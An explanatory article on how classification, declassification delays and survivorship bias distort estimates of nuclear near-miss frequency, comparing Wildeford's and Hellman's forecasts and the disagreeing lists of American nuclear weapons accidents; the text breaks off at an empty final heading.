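# How secrecy and survivorship distort estimates of catastrophic near-miss frequency

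## What is a near-miss, and how does a count of them become a probability?

A near-miss, or close call, is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Researchers study near-misses because rare disasters supply too little data on their own. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, for example, so estimates of that risk rest largely on events that stopped short of one. The count of such events is incomplete because governments classify incidents, companies publish few of their own, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Researchers disagree about how much this distorts estimates of risk, and about whether it makes them too high or too low. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, whose record goes back to 1945. Forecasters of catastrophe from artificial intelligence face the same problem with a much shorter record.

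### The quantities in a forecast

An incident is a near-miss only relative to some outcome, and writers on nuclear risk choose different outcomes. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *How are we Back Here…?* (2022) gives the usual definition of a nuclear close call: an incident that could have led to at least one unintended, mistaken or unauthorised detonation or missile launch. Other writers count only incidents that could have led to a nuclear exchange between states. A bomb that almost detonates in a crashed aircraft meets the first definition but perhaps not the second. The difference matters to forecasts of war. When Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked experts how various events would change their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, the median respondent would not have changed theirs at all after an accidental detonation.

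An incident on 3 June 1980 belongs on either list. The main American warning centres all received notice of a large incoming nuclear strike. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the warning to a failed computer chip. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American procedure for such alarms. A signal from one sensor system triggers a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate it. If a second sensor system also detects a threat, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. Only a high-confidence warning leads to a Missile Attack Conference, where the president and the secretary of defense decide whether to launch. The June 1980 alarm reached the Threat Assessment Conference.

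Four further terms turn incidents like this one into a forecast.

The **base rate** is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per opportunity, and forecasts start from it. One nuclear war in the 72 years from 1945 gives a base rate of 1 in 72 per year.

The **incident rate** (λ) is the true average number of near-miss-type incidents per year, disclosed or not. It depends heavily on which incidents are counted. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that the United States held 1,500 to 2,000 Missile Display Conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, and that officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. A stricter list, discussed below, includes only ten serious incidents in the whole nuclear age.

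The **escalation probability**, p, is the chance that one such incident turns into the catastrophe. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain had ordered the torpedo armed and that another officer had talked him down. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, puts the chance of a nuclear launch in that incident at around 25%, because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon, but he offers this only as a reasonable guess (Hellman, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). The value of p must apply to the same kind of incident that λ counts. Combining the rate of routine display conferences, which have a minute chance of ending in war, with the large escalation probability of a nuclear-armed submarine under depth-charge attack would give a meaningless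 estimate.

The **disclosure probability**, d, is the chance that the public knows by now about an incident that happened. The submarine's story came out only in 2002, so a historian compiling a list in 1990 would have left out one of the most dangerous incidents on record. The forty years between the incident and its disclosure are the reporting delay. Over T years, the expected number of publicly known incidents is λ × d × T, so a forecaster estimating λ must divide the known count by both d and T. Most forecasters divide by T alone, which assumes that d is 1.

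### Why near-misses and not the disasters themselves

The ordinary way to estimate the probability of nuclear war would be to divide the number of nuclear wars by the number of years. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why the result, 1 in 72, is a poor guide. The only case is the Second World War, during which nuclear weapons were invented and only one country had them, so nobody could retaliate. The probability of war also changes from year to year with politics. Several later incidents could have become nuclear wars if events had gone slightly differently. Excluding 1945 makes the estimate worse, because the base rate is then zero.

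Hellman compares the risk of nuclear war to a coin tossed once a year since 1955, with heads meaning war. Sixty-six tails in a row leave the chance of heads very uncertain. Near-misses are like tosses in which the coin teetered on its edge before landing tails, and they provide more information about that chance. His engineering example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner in the world. In that crash, a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concordes had already been bursting tyres at ten to a hundred times the rate of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had pierced a fuel tank, so the first two steps in the chain could have been measured before anybody died.

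Hellman concedes that the analogy is loose. A cooling pump or a tyre has either failed or not, whereas a crisis can be more or less dangerous, and much depends on the people in it. A more important difference here is that nobody has a count of nuclear incidents comparable to the count of burst tyres.

### The formula

Suppose that incidents arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and that each one independently has probability p of becoming the catastrophe. Catastrophes then arrive at a rate of λp per year, and the expected number in T years is λpT. For events that arrive in this way (a Poisson process, in the language of statistics) the chance of seeing none at all is exp(−λpT). The chance of at least one is what remains:

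P = 1 − exp(−λpT)

When λpT is small, P is almost equal to it. As λpT grows, P falls further below it, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Baum and colleagues give the example of an event with a rate of 0.1 per year, which has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in a year and a 63% chance in a decade.

The formula also shows that very different definitions of an incident can in principle give the same probability, because it multiplies the number of incidents a year by the chance that each leads to war. A forecaster could arrive at a danger from false alarms of about 0.16% a year by counting one serious alarm every thirty years, with a 5% chance of war, or 1,750 display conferences a year, with a chance of about one in a million each. In practice the stricter definition is easier to use, because nobody can judge a one-in-a-million chance by reading about the incident.

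The assumptions of independence and a constant rate are strong. Incidents are not always independent. In 1980, for example, one faulty chip caused alarms on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, which could count as three incidents or one. The rate also changes. In civil nuclear power, where the data are much better, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that accidents per operating facility became rarer over time, and that a running average therefore overstates the recent rate. For nuclear war the variation is extreme. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk of the past sixty-six years. International tension also raises λ and p together. Multiplying an average λ by an average p then gives too low an answer, because the extra incidents come when each is most likely to escalate.

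### Wildeford's two percent

Peter Wildeford's 2022 forecast, *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, is a compact example of this method. The Week's *How likely is an accidental nuclear incident?* later reported his figure to general readers. Wildeford found ten accidental incidents that had a non-negligible chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. Seven were computer errors that registered something harmless as incoming weapons, and three were misreadings of an adversary's actions. None came after 1995. He put the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at about 28%, and the chance that any given incident would escalate into an exchange with at least one death at about 5%. The result was a chance of about 2% of an accidental exchange within the decade.

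The published figures of 28%, 5% and 2% are consistent, although multiplying 28% by 5% gives 1.4%, which rounds to 1%. That product is too low partly because 28% is the chance of *at least one* incident, and a decade with two or three incidents has two or three chances to go wrong. The formula accounts for this. A 28% chance over ten years corresponds to λ = −ln(0.72)/10, or about 0.033 incidents a year. With p = 0.05 and T = 10, λpT is 0.0164 and P is 1.6%, which rounds to 2%. Rounding in the inputs could also explain the difference, since all three published figures are approximate.

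The 28% deserves more scrutiny than the multiplication. There were ten incidents in the 77 years to 2022, or 0.13 a year. At that rate, the chance of another within a decade would be 73%, and the chance of an exchange would be 6.3%. Wildeford's estimate is far lower because it gives weight to the lack of incidents since 1995. A forecaster who started with no opinion about the rate and looked only at those 27 years would put the chance of an incident in the next ten at 10/37, or 27%, almost the same as the published figure. The choice of period therefore changes the final answer by a factor of about four, more than the rounding does.

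Wildeford favours the recent period because detection technology is better, there are fewer warheads, and relations between the great powers have been calmer since the Cold War, but warns that the calm might be ending. One commenter on the post replied that China's adoption of launch on warning, the readiness to fire before incoming missiles land, could by itself raise the risk by half. Secrecy also affects the quiet period since 1995 more than any other part of the record. An incident from 2012 has had only ten years to come out, compared with sixty for one from 1962. If d is much lower for recent incidents, some of the apparent decline is an artefact.

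### Hellman's one percent

Hellman's best-known estimate is for a broader event, full-scale nuclear war by any route, and he reaches it by a different method. *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) explains the method, which sets upper and lower bounds on the risk.

A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world has gone some sixty years without such a war. If incidents follow a Poisson process, the chance of that much luck is exp(−6), or about one in 400, as Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calculates. (An earlier version, Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, has less than one in 500; treating each year as a separate coin toss, 0.9 to the power 60, gives a figure of that size.)

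Hellman thinks an estimate of 0.1% a year is too low, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war was to be expected. There has been one crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis in sixty-six years, and at that rate a thousand years would bring about fifteen. Hellman puts the chance that such a crisis ends in full-scale war at more than 10%. Even at 10%, the chance of getting through all fifteen without a full-scale war would be about one in five.

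By elimination, the nearest power of ten is 1% a year, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%. The near-miss record supports the lower end of that range better than the middle. One Cuba-sized crisis per sixty-six years, times a 10% chance of war, is 0.15% a year. President Kennedy's own odds of war in 1962, between one in three and even, would raise that to between 0.5% and 0.8%. To reach 1% from Cuba-type crises alone, the chance of war in each would have to be about two in three. Hellman could fairly reply that his 10% was a minimum and that lesser crises add to the total, but those crises would then have to account for a good part of the estimate.

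His earlier work instead multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the calculation. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a crisis over Cuba, or 6% a year. One of the three did, so the next factor is one third. He then allowed 10% to 50% for the first use of a nuclear weapon in such a crisis, and another 10% to 50% for escalation from there to full-scale war. Multiplying the four factors gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year for crises involving Cuba alone. The first two factors come from history, but the last two are judgements, and their ranges account for the whole twenty-five-fold spread.

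The two forecasts are closer than they seem. Hellman's 1% a year is 9.5% over a decade, nearly five times Wildeford's 2%, but Wildeford's figure leaves out deliberate war. When Wildeford included it and averaged in other experts' forecasts, the result was about 6% for the decade, within the 3% to 26% that Hellman's range implies. Some disagreement remains, since Wildeford's 6% would include a small exchange and Hellman's figure is for a full-scale war. Both figures also predate or set aside the heightened danger that Hellman saw in the war in Ukraine. In October 2022, he compared each year of that war to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

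Some writers reject such estimates. Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's core protocols and Hellman's partner in the 2021 exchange, thinks that numbers are easy to manipulate and that the stories of the near-misses are persuasive enough without them. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, calls the assumptions behind the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of 0.35% a year "not unreasonable", but argues that nuclear danger involves an uncertainty that no calculation of odds can capture. Hellman defends the estimates by arguing that even a crude figure is useful when the proposed values range from 1% a year to one in a hundred million. That seems right for deciding whether the danger is tolerable, but it doesn't justify reading much into the difference between 1% and 2%.

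### Three filters between what happened and what is counted

Every number above is calculated from a list of known incidents. An incident gets onto such a list only if someone recognised it as dangerous, someone disclosed it, and someone survived to record it.

The people involved in a near-miss can fail to recognize it. The American crews who dropped practice depth charges in 1962 did not know they were near a nuclear weapon. Researchers working from archives can miss incidents too. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who documented several close calls in *The Limits of Safety*, thought his cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg", according to a commenter on Wildeford's post. Missing incidents makes the estimate of λ too low, and also biases the estimate of p if the missed incidents were more or less dangerous than the noticed ones.

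Disclosure depends on who keeps the records. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, warns that a well-known timeline of close calls is probably very incomplete because it draws on declassified American events. The same commenter sorted Wildeford's ten incidents by country: six were American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one involved both powers. None came from China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan or the United Kingdom, and it is hard to believe that those countries had no incidents. Even the American government's total of 32 serious weapons accidents is disputed. The variable d represents this disclosure filter. Ignoring it biases λ downward, and also distorts p if governments hide the worst incidents longest.

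Survivorship mainly distorts the estimate of p. If any escalation would have killed every potential forecaster, every forecaster will find a record in which no incident escalated, however high p was. Philosophers call this the anthropic shadow, and they dispute whether it biases estimates. It matters for both forecasts, because Hellman's ceiling of 10% rests on sixty years without a war and Wildeford's 5% rests partly on ten incidents that ended peacefully. Any bias would affect Hellman's forecast more, because a full-scale war of the kind he has in mind might leave few people to count anything, while an exchange that just met Wildeford's threshold of a single death would leave almost everyone alive to record it.

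## Why do lists of nuclear accidents and close calls disagree?

Published totals for American nuclear weapons accidents run from 32 to more than 1,000. The lists use different definitions and cover different years, and some count weapons while others count events, so the gap doesn't measure how much the government hid, and the ratio of the totals is not a sound estimate of d. Concealment does account for part of the gap, and in at least one case the records are good enough to show it.

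### How the official list grew

The Pentagon's list had 17 accidents in 1968, 27 by 1977 and 32 in its final version, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014). The preface to that final version, the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, gives a slightly different history. The Air Force released 26 summaries in 1977, and the department wrote a 27th after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas in September 1980. Researchers spent the following winter going through the armed services' records, and the list grew by five.

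Very little of this growth came from new accidents. The final version marks the accidents that were also on the 1968 list. Of the 22 accidents up to March 1961, thirteen are unmarked, so the department left them out in 1968 although all were at least eight years old. Eleven of the thirteen happened before February 1958, the date of the earliest accident on both lists, so much of the growth came from moving the starting date back to 1950. Some also came from disclosure. Chuck Hansen, who compiled accidents from declassified records, found that in only 14 of the 32 cases had the department acknowledged at the time that nuclear weapons were involved (Hansen, in *The Oops List*).

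The researchers also removed two events. At Moses Lake, Washington, in 1963, only a small retrorocket had fired, and the missile was intact. In January 1966 a nuclear warhead came off a Navy Terrier missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. The department reclassified the Terrier case as a "significant incident", and Maggelet and Oskins have since put it back on their own list. Nobody was hiding the case by then, and the compilers agree about what happened. They disagree only about whether a dented warhead counts as an accident.

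### What the definition leaves out

The department treats an unexpected event as an accident if it results in any of six things:

- an accidental or unauthorised launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon or a radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or component, including dropping it from an aircraft on purpose
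- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

The military also has code names for these events. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Navy's 1978 definitions. A Nucflash is an accidental or unauthorised event that could start a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. A Broken Arrow is any other event on the list above. A Bent Spear is a significant incident that falls short of both, such as the Terrier's dented warhead, and a Dull Sword is anything less. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of American nuclear weapons accidents, adds the term Empty Quiver for the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon. The Navy's text puts those events under Broken Arrow, so a stolen bomb could appear in either category.

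Most of the six criteria describe damage, loss or contamination, and none measures how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear material in it. Crews often kept an early bomb's nuclear capsule separate from the rest of the weapon. In March 1958, a B-47 bomber with no capsule on board accidentally dropped a bomb on South Carolina, where its conventional explosive wrecked a house and injured six people.

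Schlosser also points out that a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile would not count as a Broken Arrow. Lightning hit Jupiters in Italy at least four times between October 1961 and August 1962, according to Hansen. Each strike activated the missile's batteries, and two strikes also released gas into the warhead's core, which partly armed it. For forecasting accidental nuclear detonations, the official list therefore includes 16 cases too many and omits at least a few relevant ones.

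Maggelet and Oskins count about 66 American accidents, roughly twice the official 32. They use the Pentagon's 1957 definition, including a note that covers major mechanical damage even without fire, explosion or contamination. Their total seems to consist of the official 32, 28 more from their own table, four failed Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, and two unexploded test devices that lay underground in Nevada for years. Secrecy cannot explain why the official list omits the Thor failures, because the Pentagon told the press about at least two of them and *Time* magazine published the news.

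### The fire at Lakenheath

Two very similar fires are better evidence of concealment than any of the totals. On 18 January 1959, at an American base in the Pacific, an F-100 fighter's external fuel tanks came off, exploded and burned when somebody pressed the starter button during a practice alert. The plane was carrying a nuclear weapon, but the capsule was not nearby, and fire crews put out the flames in about seven minutes. On 16 January 1961, at Lakenheath in England, the tanks came off another F-100 as its engine started. Burning fuel engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, which was scorched and blistered by the time firefighters reached it.

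The official list includes the 1959 fire but omits the 1961 fire at Lakenheath. A difference in definition cannot explain the omission, because the 1961 fire did at least as much damage to a more dangerous weapon. Diplomacy is a more likely explanation. Hansen reports that in 1956 the US Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence agreed to deny the presence of nuclear weapons in any accident with an American nuclear bomber in England. Schlosser says both governments denied the Lakenheath fire.

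Despite the agreement, the official list includes at least one British accident. Its entry for July 1956 describes a B-47 that crashed into a store of nuclear bombs at an "Overseas Base", which the Center for Defense Information identified as Lakenheath too. The Pentagon could have listed the fire in the same way, without naming the place. The fire is also missing from Maggelet and Oskins's table of additions, so even their longer list is incomplete.

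Secrecy can also keep a doubtful case unresolved for decades. Hansen describes a fire in February 1958 at Greenham Common, another English base. He says the explosives in at least one nuclear weapon went off and plutonium spread beyond the fence. The Air Force has never admitted that nuclear weapons were there, and the British government said in 1985 that one B-47 had merely taxied into another. Maggelet and Oskins, who wrote partly to dispel myths about supposed accidents, do not include the fire among their additions.

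### A thousand accidents and incidents

The longest list is the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), a formerly secret document that Schlosser obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Schlosser, it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967. The official list has 21 accidents for the same period, so the crude ratio is nearly fifty to one.

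The document was secret enough that Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had not seen it until Schlosser showed it to them. But most of the ratio comes from the document's low threshold for inclusion. The agency's "accidents" include a crushed detonator, a case of detonators that something had fallen on, and jet fuel that had leaked into a bomb. Its "incidents" include a faulty air sampler that gave a false alarm for radioactive gas, and a van that overturned because the driver had dozed off. An entry also doesn't always represent a single event, since one covers three separate crashes in which aircraft burned with live weapons aboard.

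Some entries also duplicate the official list. The agency describes a B-47 that caught fire on take-off, crashed from about 1,500 feet and left a crater 35 feet across. The official entry for 4 November 1958, at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas, has the same details.

A few of the least damaging entries are among the most useful to a forecaster. In each of the first five accidents in the document, an electrical pulse fired the detonators' wires in an inert training bomb. In one, a crew lowered a bomb from an aircraft without first disconnecting its arming wires. The wires pulled out, and the bomb went through its normal firing sequence. The agency had heard of very similar accidents on three occasions. The Pentagon's later definition would exclude these accidents because nobody was hurt and nothing burned, but the same mistake with a live bomb could have detonated it.

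Crews did make that mistake with live bombs. The physicist Harold Agnew told Schlosser that in 1960 he watched handlers at a NATO base pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 atomic bomb while unloading it. Schlosser adds that people rarely wrote down such mistakes, so even 1,000 is not an upper limit.

### Counting weapons instead of accidents

Two other totals, 272 and about 1,200, come from studies associated with Sandia, and writers sometimes cite one or the other as the number of accidents. According to Hansen, a 1973 Sandia report that drew on a classified Army compilation found that 1,250 American nuclear weapons had been in accidents or incidents between 1950 and 1968. Of those, 272 had been in some kind of impact. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* gives a minimum of 1,200 for the same years, which is probably the same tally or a closely related one.

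Both figures count weapons, and one accident can involve several. The bomber that crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 was carrying four, and a B-58 that caught fire in Indiana in 1964 had five. Dividing 1,250 by 32 therefore doesn't give a meaningful ratio.

The breakdown of the 272 is more informative than the total:

- 107 bombs or rockets that people dropped during storage, assembly or loading
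- 48 warheads in drops and accidents on launch pads or in silos
- 41 weapons aboard aircraft that crashed
- 26 warheads in containers, in accidents during storage, assembly or loading
- 24 weapons that crews jettisoned or released by mistake
- 22 weapons in crashes on the ground
- 4 weapons that somebody crushed or punctured

The official list has no case of a bomb dropped during loading, although drops in storage, assembly and loading are the largest group. It covers air crashes much more fully. The crashes it describes up to 1966 involved about twenty weapons, and the 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, adds a few more. That leaves between ten and twenty of the 41 weapons unexplained.

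The accidents missing from the Pentagon's list may not all have been concealed. In 1977, for example, an Army helicopter carrying nuclear weapons crashed in West Germany without seriously damaging them. Four years later the Pentagon maintained that the Army had never had an accident serious enough for the list, which may have been true by the Pentagon's own definition.

Writers who repeat these numbers often confuse what was counted. Greenpeace counted 383 nuclear weapons involved in Navy incidents between 1965 and 1977, but A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado's *"Broken Arrow" Events* reports them as 383 Broken Arrows. The Perry Project's page gives the official total as 32 in one paragraph and 33 in the next.

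| Total | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Accidents, by the Pentagon's later definition | 1950–1980 | Department of Defense |
| About 66 | Accidents, by the definition of 1957 | From 1945 | Maggelet and Oskins |
| 233 | Navy incidents | 1965–1983 | General Accounting Office, in Hansen |
| 272 | Weapons in impacts | 1950–1968 | Sandia, in Hansen |
| 383 | Weapons in Navy incidents | 1965–1977 | Greenpeace, in Hansen |
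| About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents of any severity | 1957–1967 | Defense Atomic Support Agency |
| 1,250 | Weapons in accidents or incidents | 1950–1968 | Sandia, in Hansen |

### How much of the gap is secrecy?

The gap shrinks as the definitions get closer. The agency has 1,000 entries, about fifty times as many as the official list. Maggelet and Oskins, who reviewed hundreds of incident reports and kept to one definition, counted about twice as many as the official list, and part of that difference comes from the broader wording of 1957.

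A figure from 1961 falls in between. Soon after President Kennedy took office, officials told him there had been more than 60 accidents with nuclear weapons since the Second World War, according to a *Newsweek* report that the Center for Defense Information quotes. The official list has 21 up to that point. But the figure comes without a definition of what counted as an accident. It included two accidental launches of nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles. Neither is on the official list, perhaps because the Pentagon counts a launch only if it could have led to war.

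The official list of serious accidents might therefore be short by a factor of two or three, and nobody can say how much of that gap is due to concealment. A forecaster who used the fifty-to-one ratio would set d at 2% and multiply λ by fifty. That would be defensible only with a much smaller p, because most of the extra incidents pose very little danger.

### Lists of false alarms and crises

None of these totals includes the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which was not a weapons accident. Events that might have started a war are on separate lists. One of the best known is in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British research institute Chatham House. It describes 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. The report excludes weapons accidents, so its list has no case in common with the Pentagon's.

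The Chatham House list also differs from Wildeford's list of ten, although the totals are close. Most of Wildeford's cases are computer errors, but only four of the Chatham House cases are false alarms from warning systems. At least five of the Chatham House cases involve an escalating conflict, among them the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and two confrontations between India and Pakistan. Lewis and colleagues exclude the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think calculated moves drove it more than misperception did. They also divide the Cuban missile crisis, which Hellman treats as one event, into three cases, and add a spy's false warning from a few weeks later.

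These choices can change a trend as well as a total. The Chatham House list includes two cases from Wildeford's quiet period after 1995, the Kargil crisis of 1999 and the standoff over Kashmir in 2001 and 2002. Wildeford had good reason to leave them out of a forecast of *accidental* war, but someone forecasting nuclear war in general could not use that quiet period as evidence of a decline.

Some dangerous events are on none of these lists. In August 2007 a bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, apparently without knowing what they were carrying, and the missiles sat unguarded for hours. The National Security Archive (2022) mentions that flight alongside one from March 2022, when India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. The Indian accident could have started a war between two nuclear powers, though it involved no nuclear weapon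 or false warning.

### Which countries are missing?

Six of Wildeford's ten cases are American, and seven nuclear-armed countries have none. The Chatham House list is much less American. The Soviet Union or Russia appears in six of its 13 cases, the United States in four, India and Pakistan together in two, and Britain and Israel in one each. (One case involves both superpowers.) Counting crises as well as accidents adds four of the seven missing countries, so some of the skew in Wildeford's list comes from its narrower definition.

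China, France and North Korea have no case on either list. Lewis and colleagues warn that little is publicly known about incidents in China and North Korea, and that the lack of known cases does not mean there were none. They also think it unfair that open governments look more dangerous. The United States and Britain have released more about their near-misses than other countries have, so they receive more scrutiny.

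The imbalance is greater for weapons accidents. Maggelet and Oskins list about 66 for the United States, six for the Soviet Union and none for British weapons. Four of the six Soviet accidents involved submarines. Part of the difference may be real, because the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air until 1968, and many of its accidents happened on those flights or while aircraft were moving weapons between bases. But Schlosser expects the Soviet Union also had a number of Broken Arrows, given its high rate of industrial accidents and the 1957 explosion at its Kyshtym nuclear plant.

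If a country discloses almost nothing, the expected number of known incidents is close to zero whether it has had one serious incident or fifty. China's empty record is therefore very weak evidence that its weapons are safer than America's, and a longer list of American cases would not make that evidence stronger.

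## How does declassification decide which incidents become known, and when?

A near-miss inside a government usually becomes public only after six steps. Somebody has to write the incident down, and the file has to survive. An outsider usually has to ask for the file, and an official has to agree to release it after a review. A researcher then has to read it, and has to recognise what it describes. If nine in ten incidents got through each step, only 53% would become known. The steps can also take decades, so a steady rate of incidents can look like a falling one because many recent incidents are not yet public.

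In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces prepared for a real attack. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, did not raise the alert level of American forces in response. Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was, partly because many of the files remain secret.

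### Writing it down

Perroots did not put his worries in writing until January 1989, more than five years later, as he retired from running the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the National Security Archive, a non-profit research group at George Washington University, his memo led the president's intelligence advisory board to investigate. The board's staff conducted more than 75 interviews and wrote a 94-page report, which is now one of the main sources on the war scare. If Perroots had not written the memo, there might have been no report to declassify.

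People responsible for a mistake have less reason to write about it. According to the publisher's summary of Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, incomprehension, political manoeuvring and cover-ups limited what anyone learned from dangerous incidents. Sagan gives an example in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents. When the Titan II missile exploded in Arkansas in 1980, the spark came from a fan that an airman, David Livingston, had switched on. Livingston died. The Air Force asserted that nobody had ordered him to touch the fan, but the airman who had gone in with him strongly disputed this. A historian who had only the Air Force's account would not know about the dispute.

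Officials can also record an incident fully and then remove it from the copies they share. In *Countdown to Declassification*, Nate Jones (2013) describes a 1984 American intelligence estimate of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. The State Department asked for a sanitised version for NATO allies. That version left out the exercise and the Soviet response to it, even though they were the reason for the estimate. Countries that had taken part in the exercise therefore did not learn from that version how Moscow had reacted. The full estimate stayed secret for two decades.

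### Which files survive

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shredded many of its documents in late 1989 as the communist government collapsed. According to the historian Vojtech Mastny, its officers spared papers that showed their agents' professional competence and could make them look like peacemakers.

That choice can bias a count of near-misses in two ways. Blunders disappear from the files, which makes the incident rate λ look too low. The surviving papers may also exaggerate the danger of the incidents they describe, because an agent can look like a peacemaker only if there was a war to prevent. That would make the escalation probability p look too high. For example, the East German spy Rainer Rupp has said that his handlers asked him during Able Archer whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he told them he saw no sign of it, but historians can confirm only part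 of his story.

Recent files may be in more danger than old ones, even if nobody deliberately destroys them. An email from 2005 may already be gone, even though a paper log from 1962 can sit in a box for decades until somebody opens it. The political science site Good Authority warns that declassification could collapse under the volume of emails, text messages and video conferences, if agencies preserve them at all. Some agencies could not produce emails that were three years old.

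### Review after 25 years

According to Wildeford's post, American documents are generally declassified after 25 years. The rule comes from a presidential order, the current version of which dates from 2009. Records of permanent historical value are supposed to be declassified automatically at that age, even if no one has reviewed them. But agencies can exempt material in nine categories, including information that would expose human intelligence sources, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, reveal war plans still in force, or seriously harm foreign relations.

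The rule is much less automatic than it sounds, because any federal agency can claim an interest in a document (an "equity") and insist on reviewing it separately. Jones reports that a single request about Able Archer went to 14 agencies, which still had not finished twenty months later. The same article describes a backlog of 357 million pages that had passed their declassification dates. President Obama had ordered officials to clear it by the end of 2013. By August of that year they had released 71.5 million pages (20%) and refused to release another 46.5 million, about two in five of the pages they had reviewed. They had not yet reviewed the remaining 239 million.

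The 25-year limit does not apply to information about nuclear weapons, which has its own rules. Restricted Data covers the production of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name, covers the military use of the weapons, including where the United States has deployed them. A report on a weapons accident at a foreign base is therefore likely to contain protected information, even if the accident itself is no longer sensitive.

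In the late 1990s, Congress worried that nuclear secrets had slipped into files that were already open, and it passed the Kyl-Lott amendment. Reviewers then had to check the records of nearly every agency for such secrets, including the applications of Americans who had wanted to marry Vietnamese citizens during the Vietnam War. The National Security Archive (2023) traces a record of President Kennedy's conversation with the head of NATO in February 1962. The State Department published it with cuts in 1994, and the National Archives opened the full text several years later. Kyl-Lott reviewers withdrew it in the early 2000s, and it stayed closed for about twenty years. The reviewers also withdrew telegrams about Okinawa that did not mention nuclear weapons.

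Unless news of a near-miss gets out some other way, 25 years is closer to the minimum delay than to the average. In 2022, for example, the National Security Archive posted a newly declassified weapons safety report that the Sandia laboratory had written in October 1961.

### Asking for it

Most of the important documents on nuclear accidents became public because someone requested them or searched for them. The National Security Archive published a sample of the documents cited in Schlosser's book, almost all of which had come from its own specific requests or from research at the National Archives. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents also became public because Schlosser requested it.

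Researchers can seek the release of classified records through two procedures. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency improperly withholds them. Mandatory declassification review lets anyone ask an agency to reconsider whether a particular document should stay classified, and eventually appeal a refusal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Both can be slow. The National Archives had a 12-year backlog of declassification requests in 2023, and its declassification centre needed at least 70 more full-time staff to begin reducing it.

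Requests also favour incidents that researchers already know about, because outsiders cannot press for records of an incident they have never heard of. The National Security Archive fought for about twelve years to get the advisory board's report on the war scare, and received it in 2015. Outsiders did not learn that the Perroots memo existed until then, so they could not have requested it by name earlier. Jones got more than a thousand pages about Able Archer partly because sympathetic officials suggested which titles and filing systems to ask for.

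Some researchers give up on studies because they cannot get the documents they need. The historian Richard Immerman, in *History, Strategy, and the Imperative of Declassification*, describes how David Rosenberg changed historians' understanding of American nuclear planning by getting hundreds of documents declassified. Rosenberg also planned a broader study of nuclear and naval strategy, but abandoned it because he could not get enough documents.

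Declassification can change how serious a known incident appears without adding a new one to the list. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The crash was never a secret, but the military insisted for years that the bombs had not been in danger of detonating. A 1969 document by a nuclear weapons safety supervisor, which Schlosser obtained and Slate (2013) reported on, undermined this assurance. A forecaster counting accidents in 1990 would have included Goldsboro but underestimated its seriousness, so the delay distorted p without affecting λ.

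### Sagan in the archives

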